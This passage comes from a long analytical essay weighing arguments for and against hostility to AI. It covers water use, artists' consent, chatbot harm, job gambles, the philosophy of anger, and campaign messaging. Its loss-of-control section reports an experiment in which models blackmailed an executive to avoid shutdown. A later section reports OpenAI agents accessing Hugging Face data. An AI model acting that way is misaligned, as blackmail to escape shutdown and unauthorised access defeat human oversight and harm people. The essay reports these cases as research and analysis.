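Claims about water are weakest at the national level. In Noahpinion's *I love AI. Why doesn't everyone?*, the economics blogger Noah Smith relies on calculations by Andy Masley, who found the error in Hao's book. Masley estimates that American data centres accounted for about 0.2% of US freshwater use in 2023, including the water used to generate their electricity. On site, they used about 50 million gallons a day, or 0.04% of the national total and 3% of what the golf industry consumes. AI was responsible for only about a fifth of that.

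Those figures predate much of the building boom, but Masley expects on-site use in 2030 to reach only 8% of golf's current consumption. A larger problem is that national figures don't show the effect on local water supplies. Smith quotes a Rolling Stone article that cites a Bloomberg analysis, which found that about two-thirds of data centres built or in development since 2022 are in places with high water stress. In Cerrillos, Google's permit would have let one data centre use slightly more water than the whole district.

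A resident can have a good objection to a particular site's water use even though AI uses little of the nation's water. Changing the cooling system may answer the objection, as Google's switch to air cooling would have done in Cerrillos. But air cooling usually takes more electricity, so it can add to concerns about power.

### Creative work used without permission

Many artists object that companies trained image and text generators on their work without asking. For *I Just Don't Want My Work Being Fed Into The AI Blender* (2026), Taylor, Mire and colleagues interviewed 15 queer artists in the United States, including illustrators, a musician and writers of fan fiction. Nine disliked generative AI, two liked it and four were neutral. Eight of the 15 never used it. The researchers recruited participants through Reddit and Twitter, so the interviews help explain why some artists object but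 can't show how common the objection is.

One example is a painting that Keith Haring deliberately left incomplete shortly before dying of AIDS, to represent lives the disease had interrupted. In late 2023 somebody posted a version that AI had "finished". The post may have cost nobody any money, but it angered people because it overrode Haring's decision and defeated the point of the work.

Lost income is harder to measure, because an illustrator rarely hears about a commission that went to an image generator instead. Anthropic's $1.5 billion settlement with authors gives some idea of the legal stakes, but it isn't an estimate of what AI has cost writers. In June 2025, before the settlement, the judge ruled that training on lawfully bought books was fair use, an exception to copyright, but that keeping a library of pirated copies was not. Other lawsuits involve different facts, so the ruling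 didn't settle the law for the whole industry.

A company that trained only on licensed pictures could escape the complaint about using work without permission, but some of the artists interviewed would still object. They value art as something people make with and for each other, and they see generative AI as cutting the ties between people, which a licence fee wouldn't repair.

### Injury to users

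Adam Raine, a 16-year-old, died by suicide in April 2025. His parents sued OpenAI that August, alleging that ChatGPT encouraged his plans and discouraged him from confiding in his family. OpenAI denies that it caused his death. Cases like this are among the most serious complaints about AI, but a lawsuit can't show how often chatbots make a crisis worse.

That October, OpenAI estimated that about 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. With 800 million weekly users at the time, that came to about 1.2 million people. The figure indicates how many vulnerable people depend on the chatbot responding well, but it doesn't measure how many were harmed or helped, since people may turn to a chatbot because they are already in distress.

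Research on AI companions, chatbots designed for friendship or romance, has found both benefits and signs of harm. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), an annual survey of the field, cites a study in which companions reduced loneliness about as much as contact with another person did. In another study, 6.2% of users reported that their mental health had improved. But the report notes that emotional dependence is associated with psychological distress, and that nobody knows whether companions provide lasting relief from loneliness or eventually isolate people.

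None of these figures is specific to minors, for whom the case for restrictions is stronger. Adults can choose to accept some risk in return for companionship, but most societies don't leave that kind of choice to a 13-year-old, which is why they have age limits for alcohol and gambling. In November 2025 the companion chatbot company Character.AI stopped letting under-18s hold open-ended conversations with its characters. Such measures are possible because the harm comes from particular products and their design, so it gives no reason to oppose other AI, such as software that reads X-rays.

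### Loss of human control

The fear is that developers will build systems that are more capable than people, pursue goals nobody intended, and resist correction. This has never happened, so there is no accident rate. Researchers can only test whether existing models behave similarly.

In a 2025 experiment, *Agentic Misalignment*, Anthropic gave 16 models from several developers control of email accounts at invented companies. In one scenario, the model learned from the emails that an executive was having an affair and was about to shut it down. In 96% of trials, Anthropic's own Claude Opus 4 threatened to expose the affair.

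The researchers designed the scenario to leave the model few other ways to avoid being shut down, and they said they knew of no such behaviour in real use. The 96% is therefore evidence that a model can act against the people in charge of it, but not an estimate of how often it will. Developers have also replaced those models, so the figure is weak evidence of how current ones behave.

Some opponents argue that the case for delaying AI doesn't require a precise probability of catastrophe. A delay would postpone benefits by a few years, whereas losing control of AI might be permanent, so even a modest chance of it could justify waiting. This reasoning is sound if there is some evidence that the chance isn't negligible. Without such evidence, it would also justify halting any technology for which someone can imagine a catastrophe. People disagree about whether experiments like Anthropic's provide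 that evidence.

Of these harms, loss of human control comes closest to counting against AI itself, because it would come from the systems' abilities and not from a careless owner. But it applies to the most capable general systems, not to a program that only reads mammograms.

### Benefits that opposition could delay

Stopping or slowing AI also harms people if it keeps something useful from them. Driverless cars are one of the best-measured examples. Fortune reported in November 2026 that Waymo's cars, over more than 270 million miles, had been in 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers would have been over the same distance. The analysis is Waymo's own and covers the places and conditions in which the company chooses to drive.

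In medicine, a Swedish trial of about 106,000 women, published in The Lancet Digital Health in 2025, found 6.4 breast cancers per thousand women with AI-supported screening, compared with 5.0 under standard screening. AI support also cut the number of scans radiologists had to read by 44%. Because the researchers assigned women to the two groups at random, the difference is much easier to attribute to AI than the changes in young people's employment are.

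Whether opposition sacrifices these benefits depends on its target. A halt to all new AI could delay robotaxis and cancer screening, but a ban on companion chatbots for children would not. Benefits and harms also often reach different people. Pedestrians benefit if robotaxis are less likely to hit them, but the taxi drivers whom robotaxis replace lose their livelihoods.

### Where experts and the public disagree

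AI experts are far more hopeful about most of this than the public is, according to Pew surveys reported by Stanford HAI. In 2024, Pew asked 5,410 American adults and 1,013 experts what effect AI would have over the next 20 years.

| Area | Experts expecting a positive effect | Public expecting a positive effect |
|---|---|---|
| Medical care | 84% | 44% |
| How people do their jobs | 73% | 23% |
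| The economy | 69% | 21% |
| School education | 61% | 24% |
| Arts and entertainment | 48% | 20% |
| Personal relationships | 22% | 7% |
| News | 18% | 10% |
| Elections | 11% | 9% |

The 50-point gap on work is about how people do their jobs, not whether they will have one. When asked about the number of jobs, 64% of the public and 39% of experts expected fewer. Only 19% of experts expected more, so as a group they were optimistic about how people will work but leaned pessimistic about employment.

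Pew's experts lived in the United States, had written for or presented at AI conferences, and did work or research related to AI. They are well placed to judge what models can do and how quickly those models will improve. But somebody who builds image classifiers has no special knowledge of labour markets, so a labour economist is a better guide to them. The person building classifiers may also earn a living from the technology's success.

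The public is better placed to judge other matters. Loudoun County residents who live beside a data centre know what that is like, and illustrators know whether clients still hire them. Whether slightly cheaper services are worth a higher risk of losing a job is a question of values, on which an engineer's preference counts no more than a cashier's. But people can't tell from living near a data centre how much it added to their latest utility bill.

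Ignorance of what AI can do doesn't fully explain the gap either. In separate forecasts reported by Stanford HAI, experts expected AI to assist with 18% of American working hours by 2030, while the public expected 10%. Experts also rated a transformative technological event by 2040 as 30 points more likely than the public did. If the experts are right about the pace, people have more change to worry about than they realise.

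### Noah Smith's case against the critics

Smith thinks hostility to AI depends heavily on bad arguments. He calls the claim that AI uses excessive amounts of water a myth, and asks why critics repeat it when they could point to the strain on power grids, which he considers a real problem. He also objects to critics who treat job losses as established fact. He says the studies they cite are guesses about which jobs AI will affect, not forecasts of how many will disappear. He thinks people who already dislike AI accept such claims without checking them.

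He is largely right about the national figures on water, but the evidence on jobs has moved somewhat against him. He accepted that one study had found slower hiring of young workers but said job losses had not materialised. The gap for young workers has grown since researchers first reported it, though its cause is still uncertain.

Some of the most alarming forecasts come from the AI industry itself. Krugman points out that Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, predicted in 2025 that AI could eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs and push unemployment as high as 20% within five years. A worker who believed this was trusting an expert. Even if most people who oppose AI do so for bad reasons, there may still be good reasons to oppose it.

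Smith's broader argument is historical. Farming, industry and new media all caused trouble, he writes, but few people wish that nobody had invented them. He admits that worry about a new technology can be reasonable, because nobody knows yet who will be worse off. Still, he expects society to learn to deal with AI's problems, as it learned to deal with those of earlier technologies.

One way that societies have dealt with such problems is by restricting technologies, sometimes severely:

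- **Leaded petrol** made engines run more smoothly but damaged children's brains. Governments phased it out for road vehicles, the last of them in 2021.
- **Chlorofluorocarbons**, used in refrigerators and spray cans, thinned the ozone layer, which blocks harmful ultraviolet light. Countries agreed in 1987 to cut their production.
- **Thalidomide**, a sedative that pregnant women took for nausea, caused birth defects in more than 10,000 children worldwide. Frances Kelsey, an American drug regulator, had refused to approve it without better evidence of safety, which spared the United States most of the harm.

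Few people regret these restrictions, so the history supports Smith less than it first appears to. Modern drivers judge cars after decades of rules that removed some of their worst effects. Some of those rules exist because people complained, and things might not have worked out if everyone had trusted that they would.

The same cases also give little support to opposing a whole field of technology. Drivers kept their cars after governments banned leaded petrol, and families kept their refrigerators after CFCs were phased out. Doctors now prescribe thalidomide, under strict controls, for complications of leprosy and for a blood cancer. The 1972 treaty on biological weapons is a better example of a ban on an entire technology, but those weapons had almost no civilian uses, unlike AI, which people use to do homework and detect tumours. Opponents who want a similar ban on AI need to show that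 its dangers can't be separated from its uses.

### When a higher average income leaves workers worse off

Workers can reasonably oppose AI even if it makes their country richer on average. Suppose everybody starts with the same income, and AI raises the income of 90% of workers by 5% but cuts the income of the other 10% by 40%. Average income would rise by 0.5% (0.9 × 1.05 + 0.1 × 0.6 = 1.005).

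A worker may not know which group they will be in. An extra $1,000 matters more to someone on a low income than to someone on a high one. Economists often represent this by measuring the value of income with its natural logarithm, written ln. On that scale, a given percentage change has the same value at any starting income, and a large loss hurts more than an equally large gain helps. Someone who loses 40% of their income needs a 67% rise to recover it.

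A 5% gain is worth ln 1.05, or about 0.049. A 40% loss is worth ln 0.6, or about −0.511, which is more than ten times as large. Weighting each by its probability gives 0.9 × 0.049 − 0.1 × 0.511, or about −0.007. For the worker, the change is as bad as a certain loss of 0.7% of their income. Opposing it is therefore rational for this worker, even though average income would rise and they will probably gain.

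Compensation can reverse the answer. There are nine winners for every loser, so if each winner pays 1.5% of their original income into a fund for the losers, each loser receives 13.5%.

| Payment by each winner | Winners' income | Losers' income | Average income | Value to a worker who doesn't know their group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | +5% | −40% | +0.5% | −0.007 |
| 1.5% | +3.5% | −26.5% | +0.5% | +0.0002 |
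| 4.4% | +0.6% | No change | +0.5% | +0.005 |

With the 1.5% payment, the worker is slightly better off accepting AI, although the losers still give up more than a quarter of their income. With a payment of about 4.4%, nobody loses and the winners still gain a little. A worker who opposed AI only because of the gamble would then have no reason to oppose it.

The result depends on the numbers. If fewer than about 8.7% of workers stood to lose 40%, the gamble would be worth taking even without compensation. Nobody knows the real figures for AI. Most workers also have some idea of their own odds, and a trainee in customer service faces a worse gamble than a surgeon close to retirement.

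When a government decides whether to allow a technology, compensation may be only a promise. A worker who doubts that promise is still in the position shown in the first row of the table. That worker can therefore rationally oppose AI until the payments are law and support it afterwards, without changing their mind about the technology.

The calculation counts only income, and people who lose their work may lose more than that. Irwin and Brown report that Gene Sperling, an economic adviser to three presidents, would put full employment ahead of cash payments. He wants to spend revenue from AI's productivity gains on creating jobs in areas such as caregiving and education. He argues that workers can demand better pay and conditions when they have other job offers, and that a cheque for lost wages doesn't give them that bargaining power.

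## Whether hostility is justified, or only criticism

Much criticism of AI is about how it is developed or used, not the technology itself. A worker may oppose AI only until the government guarantees compensation, and someone can object to a company copying novels, or vote against a data centre, without having strong feelings about AI in general. Hostility is settled opposition to all AI, so justifying it requires either a reason that applies to all AI or a reason for refusing to make exceptions.

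### Moser's case against disclaimers

In his August 2025 essay *I Am An AI Hater*, Anthony Moser explains why he refuses to make exceptions. Polite critics, he writes, begin by saying that they aren't against AI entirely, or that it might be fine in a few years or for some other purpose. They have then granted that it must be useful to somebody, and have to debate how and when to use it. Moser thinks they grant this because rich, clever and respected people keep saying so. He calls being a hater "a kind of integrity" because it means being willing to disagree with anyone, even if that is rude.

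He is right that the disclaimers remove the burden of proof from those selling AI. Suppose a school is deciding whether to buy an AI tutor, and everyone at the meeting begins by agreeing that AI obviously has a place in the classroom. The seller then no longer has to show that students learn from the tutor. A parent who refuses to agree puts that burden back on the seller.

The argument is weaker once there is evidence. A critic who cites the Swedish trial in which AI support helped radiologists find more breast cancers isn't deferring to anyone. Someone who automatically rejects whatever AI executives say lets those executives decide their views as much as someone who automatically agrees.

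It is also hard to explain why AI is hateful without implying what would make it less so. The blog post *I'm an AI hater* praises Moser's essay and quotes it at length. The blogger thinks most AI tools are bad but would fight them even if they were good, because AI tools "in their current form" are immoral at a time of environmental collapse. "In their current form" is the kind of disclaimer Moser rejects, since it implies that tools that do less environmental damage might be acceptable.

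*Glorifying ignorance*, a reply on another blog, accepts all of Moser's reasons but not the label "hater". The blogger had recently seen several friends with disabilities use AI in ways earlier technology had not allowed, and asks "who am I to hate on the technology that is useful to them".

This doesn't excuse any wrong that AI companies have done. A blind man who uses a chatbot to describe photographs can still think that its developer should have paid the photographers. But it counts against demanding that everyone give up AI, because he would lose much more than a person who uses the same chatbot to write birthday messages. Moser's rule against disclaimers hardly allows for this difference.

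### Refusal as a position

Refusing to use AI is easier to justify than hostility to it, because refusal need not make demands on anyone else. A vegetarian doesn't have to prove that everybody should stop eating meat, and an illustrator can turn down AI work without deciding whether hospitals should use AI.

Some defenders of refusing to use AI challenge the assumption that the only choice is how to adapt to it. Truthdig's *Large Language Muddle* describes a genre it calls the "AI-and-I essay", in which literary writers explore what AI can do to their own field. The New Yorker published more than a dozen of these essays between April and July of one year. According to Truthdig, their writers say much more about what AI can do than about what it can't, and are more likely to explain why human writers can't respond than how they might. Any of them could respond by refusing to use AI.

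Refusal also protects a way of working that might otherwise disappear. If every illustrator in a town starts using image generators, a client who wants a hand-drawn book cover has nobody to hire. Some people face direct pressure to use AI. Luccioni and LaCroix report that some employers track how much their staff use it and penalise those who don't use up their quota. Video game artists say companies have forced them to use AI tools. Universities also require AI across their courses while punishing students for AI-assisted coursework, which makes it hard for students to know what refusing would involve.

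Refusing to use AI is harder to defend when people impose that refusal on others. In the 2025 talk *beyond the machine*, a designer who is ambivalent about AI complains that "the believers demand devotion, the critics demand abstinence". Writers have lost book deals, prize nominations and jobs because they were suspected of using AI. According to Luccioni and LaCroix, this has disproportionately affected Black and other nonwhite authors. Early studies found that AI-text detectors were biased against people writing in a second language, and OpenAI withdrew its own detector because it was inaccurate. Hostility to AI can therefore harm writers who have never used it.

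### Anger that fits and anger that works

In September 2025, the technologist Anil Dash objected to scathing criticism of AI on practical grounds. Dash agreed with the substance of virtually every common criticism but wrote that competing to express it as harshly as possible had done nothing to slow adoption. Dash accepted that much of this adoption happens because companies bundle AI with other products, but chatbots also top the app store charts, and people have to choose to download them. Willison's *The people do not yearn for automation* discusses an essay by the journalist Nilay Patel about how AI can be unpopular while use of ChatGPT keeps soaring.

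App downloads are only one measure of success. By the spring of 2026, local campaigners had delayed or blocked dozens of data centres, and many of those campaigns included angry public meetings. Anger may have more effect on a councillor who needs votes than on someone choosing an app.

Even anger that changes nothing could be justified. In *The Aptness of Anger*, the philosopher Amia Srinivasan (2018) distinguishes useful anger from apt anger, which is a fitting response to a real wrong. She begins with a 1965 debate at the Cambridge Union between the writer James Baldwin and the conservative William F. Buckley. Buckley said he agreed that Black Americans faced terrible injustice, but warned that anger would only hurt them. Srinivasan grants, for the sake of argument, that anger generally makes things worse, but Baldwin's anger could still be apt.

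Her everyday example is an unfaithful lover who says, "You shouldn't get angry because it's just going to make me cheat more." The prediction may be accurate, but it doesn't show that the anger is mistaken, and the lover commits a further wrong by saying it.

In Srinivasan's account, anger, unlike disappointment, is apt only if somebody has done something morally wrong. The angry person must also know about the wrong and be angry because of it, and the anger must be in proportion. A friend's lie about enjoying a meal you cooked may justify some irritation but not lifelong fury.

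Srinivasan compares apt anger to appreciating beauty. Someone who knows about an injustice and always acts correctly, but feels nothing about it, seems to be missing something. Being angry is also a way to tell others that a wrong has occurred and ask them to recognise it. She accepts that victims may sometimes do best to give up their anger, but says this is a real sacrifice. She calls it "affective injustice" when people have to choose between apt anger and their own interests.

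The concept fits some workers' experience of AI. A junior designer might be angry that her employer trained a model on her drawings, but keep quiet because the same employer is choosing whom to lay off. Srinivasan's main cases involve racism and sexism, which do far more damage, but the designer also has to choose between expressing her anger and protecting her job.

The philosopher Martha Nussbaum, in *Fear and Anger in American Politics*, calls anger "a poison to democratic politics". In her reading of the Greek playwright Aeschylus, sympathy, the rule of law and civil discussion overcome the vengeful Furies. She said in her 2017 Jefferson Lecture that angry people often get the wrong story about who did what, and that they blame individuals or groups for systemic problems those people didn't cause, according to Inside Higher Ed. She added that "sometimes a disaster is just a disaster"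 and nobody is to blame.

As Srinivasan explains it, Nussbaum's deeper objection is that anger normally includes a wish to make the offender suffer. She thinks this wish rests either on the false belief that revenge undoes the harm or on a morally suspect desire to lower the offender's status. Srinivasan replies that angry people often want recognition instead. An author whose books a company copied might want the company to admit what it did, and get no satisfaction from seeing it go bankrupt.

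The two philosophers disagree less about what people should do next. Nussbaum wants people to direct justifiable outrage towards future justice, according to EDSITEment's *2017 Jefferson Lecture*. In an interview also called *The Aptness of Anger*, Srinivasan and Law (2025) discuss how political movements can train people to use anger effectively and turn it away from scapegoats. Srinivasan says that apt anger is most often counterproductive when there is no organised movement to channel it. If so, Dash's complaint may apply better to isolated rants online than to the residents' groups fighting data centres.

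Other philosophers doubt that aptness is enough to justify anger. Paytas (2022), in *Aptness Isn't Enough*, accepts that there is something rational about judging wrongdoing accurately but argues that people should still give up anger. Bertram (2019), in *Haters gonna hate*, finds Srinivasan persuasive but points out that we need a separate theory of what is wrong to judge whether anger is apt. This matters for AI because people disagree about what is wrong. People who accept Srinivasan's whole account can still disagree about whether training a model on a published novel wrongs the novelist.

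### Three tests for hostility to AI

Neither Srinivasan nor Nussbaum was writing about AI, and either might object to how the following tests apply their ideas to it.

1. *Is there a wrong?* Somebody must have done something they shouldn't have, and it must be serious enough to justify a lasting stance. A graduate who can't find work has suffered a misfortune. If the cause was high interest rates, no AI company has wronged them.
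2. *Is the target right?* The hostility should be directed at whoever did the wrong or at what made it possible. Blaming a hospital's scan-reading software because a different company's chatbot endangered a teenager fails this test.
3. *Would the stance change if the facts did?* If the reason for someone's hostility disappeared and the hostility remained unchanged, that reason was probably not what sustained it.

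The last test is Srinivasan's requirement that the wrong itself be what makes the person angry. If someone is angry at everything a friend does, discovering that the friend has lied doesn't make the anger apt. She calls anger based on an understandable mistake excusable but inapt. That would apply to a Chilean resident who hated Google's data centre because of the mistaken thousandfold water figure.

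Principle-based objections can also pass the third test, because the relevant facts are the ones that the person's own reason depends on. A painter who thinks that only people should make art won't change her mind when image generators improve, because her objection isn't based on the quality of the pictures. But she should drop that objection to a particular picture if she learns that a person painted it.

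The third test would be weaker if Fakhoury (2021) is right to argue, in *Oppositional Anger*, that a person's own reason for anger need not match the fact that justifies it. A call-centre worker who hates AI because of a false story about its water use might then still be aptly angry, if her employer has treated her unjustly by automating her job.

Many complaints about AI pass all three tests when they are directed at one company. If a developer downloaded an author's book from a pirate library, the wrong is clear, the developer is responsible, and an apology and payment ought to change how the author feels. Hostility to AI as a whole is much harder to justify, because its target includes weather models and spam filters whose makers never used the book. The author would need to show some connection between those systems and what the developer did.

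### Whether "AI" is a real target

Luccioni and LaCroix argue that no such connection exists in the technology. The word "AI" shifts in meaning, there are no agreed criteria for what counts as AI, and the systems may have no shared nature that makes them a single kind of thing. The word still has emotional power. It implies intelligence and independence, so using it expresses a judgement as well as a description, as calling someone "cruel" does.

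For this reason they compare public hostility to a moral panic, in which alarm at a supposed threat to society's values is out of proportion to the actual harm. The classic account is the sociologist Stanley Cohen's 1972 book about mods and rockers, two British youth groups. A small incident attracts exaggerated press coverage, and public figures condemn the group involved as a danger to society. Experts offer explanations and solutions, and the authorities respond with punishment, surveillance or new laws, which often outlast the panic. The group becomes a "folk devil", a scapegoat that distracts people from the deeper causes of their anxiety.

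In Cohen's account, established authorities attack a marginal group. Luccioni and LaCroix think AI reverses part of this pattern, because the main people warning of catastrophe are executives and investors at the leading companies, and the supposed threat is an exaggerated version of their own product. A company that says its product could destroy civilisation also implies that the product is immensely powerful and therefore valuable. The same warnings can support licensing rules that are too expensive for the large companies' smaller rivals.

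The comparison with a moral panic is useful but only partly fits. Whether the alarm is out of proportion has to be judged separately for each harm. Alarm about AI's share of national water use probably is, but the decline in young people's employment in occupations exposed to AI is real, even if its cause is disputed. Luccioni and LaCroix themselves call the underlying social anxieties justified. Executives are also not the only source of the warnings. Luccioni and LaCroix mention revered researchers who fear for humanity's survival and open letters with thousands of signatures.

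People also can't tell whether a company's warning is true from its motive for giving it. A locksmith who warns about burglars will sell more locks, but the warning may still be true.

They also argue that fear of extinction distracts people from present harms such as pollution and surveillance. The surveys offer little support for this claim. In the Ipsos poll, far more Americans saw a high risk of job losses than of extinction. The distraction could be greater in a parliament, because legislators have limited time, but that would need its own evidence.

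### Whether the vagueness produces bad laws

Luccioni and LaCroix argue that if AI isn't one kind of technology, laws that govern it as one will necessarily fail. South Korea and Kazakhstan define AI by its ability to imitate human thinking, while definitions in the European Union and the United States emphasise a system's autonomy. A program that ranks job applications might count as AI in one place but not in another. Canada's proposed Artificial Intelligence and Data Act stalled and never passed. Legal scholars had complained that it would govern "high impact systems" without defining them.

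Their American example shows a different problem. A 2023 executive order placed reporting duties on models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, and they say it was outdated almost as soon as it took effect. The threshold was precise, but it was a poor guide to which models matter. Anthropic's Jared Kaplan wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026) that most Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, needed less computing than the threshold.

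Luccioni and LaCroix prefer applying existing law on negligence, consumer protection, competition and copyright, and writing new laws about particular uses. They point to a British law against models that generate child sexual abuse material and a Colorado law on discrimination by hiring software. This is good advice, but their claim that general AI laws must fail is too strong, because a general law can work when it imposes a specific duty. The EU's AI Act covers AI broadly, and since August 2026 it has required providers to mark AI-generated content. OpenAI and Anthropic say they responded by introducing watermarks, though only approved researchers and organisations can use the detection tools.

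Hostile campaigners don't have to ask for vague laws either. A town can refuse a data centre its permit without defining AI.

### The reply that AI is a political project

Opponents can answer the charge of vagueness by saying that "AI" means a political project, which AI populists believe elites are imposing on everyone else. Werdmuller (2025), in *Tech continues to be political*, describes AI in its present form as an "enclosure movement of culture and diversity" that concentrates power in a handful of vendors. Someone can be hostile to this project without objecting to a spam filter, just as someone can hate the oil industry without objecting to every use of petroleum.

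The same companies, investors and political allies are behind much of what people complain about, so one hostile stance can cover many targets. Luccioni and LaCroix agree with much of this diagnosis. They also write about corporate power, and mainly want opponents to name the people and companies responsible instead of an abstract force, which is easier to do in a lawsuit than in a slogan on a window.

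The reply works only for people who are sincerely committed to the political project. They ought to be less hostile to a model that a public library owns and trains on donated books. Some opponents wouldn't be, because they object to machines doing the work at all. *The Moralization of Artificial Intelligence* found that a single moral attitude seemed to lie behind people's objections to different uses, which would be surprising if all of them cared only about ownership. Opponents who object to machines doing the work may have good reasons, but they can't use the political project to answer the charge that their target is vague.

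### Whether alarm exaggerates what AI can do

Luccioni and LaCroix say that panic helps companies exaggerate what their products can do. Much of this claim is out of date. The Prindle Institute's *The Value of Human-Made Goods* begins with months of AI achievements in mathematics, including a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture related to prime numbers, that an Anthropic employee announced after working with the model Claude. A person who warned in 2023 that AI would soon outdo mathematicians on famous problems was not exaggerating.

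They also cite a 2025 study in which experienced open-source developers expected AI tools from early 2025 to make them 24% faster but took 19% longer when using them. *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, by the programmer Jarred Sumner, describes how one engineer supervising Claude moved about 535,000 lines of code into the programming language Rust in 11 days. That July 2026 account covers a single project, not a controlled trial, and the project may have suited AI unusually well. Still, the 2025 result is now poor evidence that AI coding tools slow programmers down.

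Strong performance in mathematics and programming doesn't show that AI will escape human control, which also depends on what goals the systems pursue and how well people can supervise them. Companies can still exaggerate about either, or about when every disease will be cured.

Another of Luccioni and LaCroix's arguments doesn't depend on how capable AI is. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI had developed went onto the internet and accessed data held by Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models and datasets. Luccioni and LaCroix say that calling the agents "rogue" made a corporate security failure look like an unpredictable quirk. Even if nobody at OpenAI intended the agents to do this, the company had built them and was responsible for containing them, a responsibility that grows as agents become more capable.

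### Which arguments survive better AI

Arguments that depend on AI working badly have lost ground. Other arguments don't depend on it, and some become more persuasive as AI improves.

| Argument against AI | Does it need AI to work badly? | Effect of recent progress |
|---|---|---|
| The tools are useless | Yes | Largely refuted |
| The tools make too many mistakes | Yes | Weaker, but varies by task |
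| AI saves no time at work | Yes | Weaker in programming, unclear elsewhere |
| AI takes people's jobs | No | Stronger |
| A few companies have too much power | No | Stronger if they control the best systems |
| Developers could lose control of AI | No | Stronger, unless safeguards keep up |
| Companies used people's work without permission | No | Little change |
| Work made by people has a special value | No | Little change |

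The claims that AI is useless and that it will take everyone's job can be compatible in the short run, because a manager who wrongly believes the software works may still replace people with it. Luccioni and LaCroix report that American employers gave AI as the reason for more than 100,000 job cuts in 2026. They also cite a study in which 56% of companies that announced staff reductions saw their share prices fall over the following months. Employers' stated reasons may be excuses, and share prices fall for many reasons, so neither figure shows how well AI did the work. A company that replaced its staff with useless software would probably have to hire people again eventually.

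Distrust of the companies can also persist after their products improve. *The AI Backlash is to be Expected* says the backlash is sometimes overstated but largely results from the industry's own conduct, and calls the distrust "well-earned". A more accurate chatbot doesn't change how its developer obtained the training data or treated the people who complained. But past conduct supports hostility only toward those responsible for it, and a new company that behaves well shouldn't be blamed for it.

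The argument from the special value of human work is unusual because its proponents can accept everything that AI companies say about their products. Suppose a model can write a eulogy that mourners couldn't distinguish from one by the dead man's daughter. The family may still want the daughter's words because they want to hear from someone who loved him, which a better model can't provide.

This argument gives people a good reason to refuse AI in parts of their own lives and to want labels showing who or what made something, but it doesn't by itself justify hostility. Someone can treasure a hand-knitted jumper without hating knitting machines. The argument becomes a reason for opposition when people can no longer find or afford human work because companies have stopped paying for it. It then depends on evidence about markets as well as on what people value.

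## How campaigners and the industry frame the opposition

Most people with a complaint about AI never join a campaign. Campaigners try to recruit them by framing the issue. Sociologists who study social movements, following David Snow and Robert Benford, divide framing into three tasks. Diagnostic framing identifies a problem and who caused it. Prognostic framing proposes a remedy and a way to achieve it. Motivational framing gives people a reason to act themselves.

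Campaigners against a data centre can fit a problem, a solution and a call to action into a three-line flyer: the developer will push up your electricity bill, the council should refuse the permit, and the hearing is on Tuesday. The developer will probably respond with counter-framing, which NPTEL's course notes *Prognostic Framing* describe as refuting an opponent's frame or reducing its effect.

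### Five kinds of opponent

| Opponents | What is wrong and who is to blame | What should be done | Reason to act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Groups that fear loss of control (PauseAI, Stop AI) | Companies are racing to build systems that nobody can control | A global pause on the most powerful systems, or a ban on artificial general intelligence | Everyone's life is at stake |
| Local data-centre groups | A developer will use local water and power while the profits go elsewhere | Refuse the permit or attach conditions | The decision is local and a few hundred people can sway it |
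| Unions and artists | Employers and AI companies use people's work to replace them | Consent, payment and a say over AI at work | Members' livelihoods |
| Left-wing politicians (Bernie Sanders) | Billionaires will take the gains while workers lose their jobs | Tax the rich and share ownership of AI | Most voters work for a living |
| Social conservatives | Technology companies expose children to harmful products | Child-protection laws, including state laws | Parents must protect their children |

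These opponents don't form a single movement. In an essay published by ZNetwork, Velislava Hillman and Nick Couldry point out that a teacher who doubts that AI helps pupils learn has little in common with a novelist suing over copyright. Opponents' methods also differ. People in AI safety had traditionally worked with laboratories and think tanks, but UnHerd's *Inside the AI resistance* (2026) describes Stop AI as trying to turn anxiety into collective action, like the British climate groups Extinction Rebellion and Just Stop Oil.

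Social conservatives launched their own coalition, the Alliance for a Better Future, in March 2026, just after the White House proposed what Axios' *New conservative group launches push for tougher AI rules* (2026) calls a light-touch framework for AI. The Daily Signal's *Pro-Family Tech Coalition Launches to Protect Kids From AI Threats* (2026) reports that the coalition wants to stop technology companies from getting rid of state protections. Its poll found that 81% of voters supported government guardrails to protect consumers and children. Few people would oppose protecting children, so the result is weak evidence of support for any particular law.

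The remedies in the table often conflict. A residents' group wins if a developer moves the project to another county, but PauseAI gains nothing from that. Unions may not want to stop AI. The Writers Guild of America's 2023 contract lets screenwriters use AI if the studio agrees, and bars studios from forcing them to. An artist paid licence fees for training data has a reason to want more training.

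Two of Sanders's positions are in tension. According to *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, he endorsed a local candidate in New Mexico who was campaigning against a $165 billion data centre. In June he also proposed, as Donald Trump did, that the public hold shares in AI companies. A public fund that owned those shares could lose money when his candidate won.

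Opponents also disagree about what the problem is. AlgorithmWatch's *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy* argues that warnings of extinction helped AI companies, partly because politicians and journalists found extinction easier to relate to than statistical bias. Luccioni and LaCroix also worry that these warnings distract from present harms.

A University of Zurich team tested whether warnings about catastrophic AI risk distract ordinary readers from present harms. Some participants read headlines about AI as a catastrophic risk, while others read about present threats or benefits. The catastrophic headlines increased fear of catastrophe, but people remained much more worried about present problems such as bias and job losses. This is good evidence against distraction among the public, but it doesn't rule out an effect on politicians, which is AlgorithmWatch's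 main concern.

### How campaigners choose and test their messages

Campaigners who fear extinction have evidence that warning about it is a poor way to recruit people. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) asked 1,063 Americans which messages would make them most likely to act, for example by signing a petition. They wrote 18 messages, three each on children, extinction, inequality, jobs, mental health, and weapons of mass destruction.

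Each person answered 15 questions. Each question showed four randomly chosen messages, and the person picked the most and least compelling. Each person saw each message about three times. This method, called maximum difference scaling, prevents people from giving every message a high score. Messages about jobs did best on average, those about children also did well, and those about extinction came last.

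The method only ranks messages, so it can't show whether even the best one would persuade anyone to act. In the team's focus groups, people cared about jobs but rarely saw the risk of losing them as a political issue. Many thought it was up to them to retrain.

Social Change Lab, a British organisation that studies protest movements, came closer to measuring action. In March 2026 it ran a randomised trial with 3,467 British adults, testing how willing they were to act after reading about different harms from AI. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* gives the results on an index where the top harm scored 100:

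| Harm | Score |
|---|---|
| Environmental damage | 100 |
| Job losses | 58 |
| Damage to relationships | 38 |
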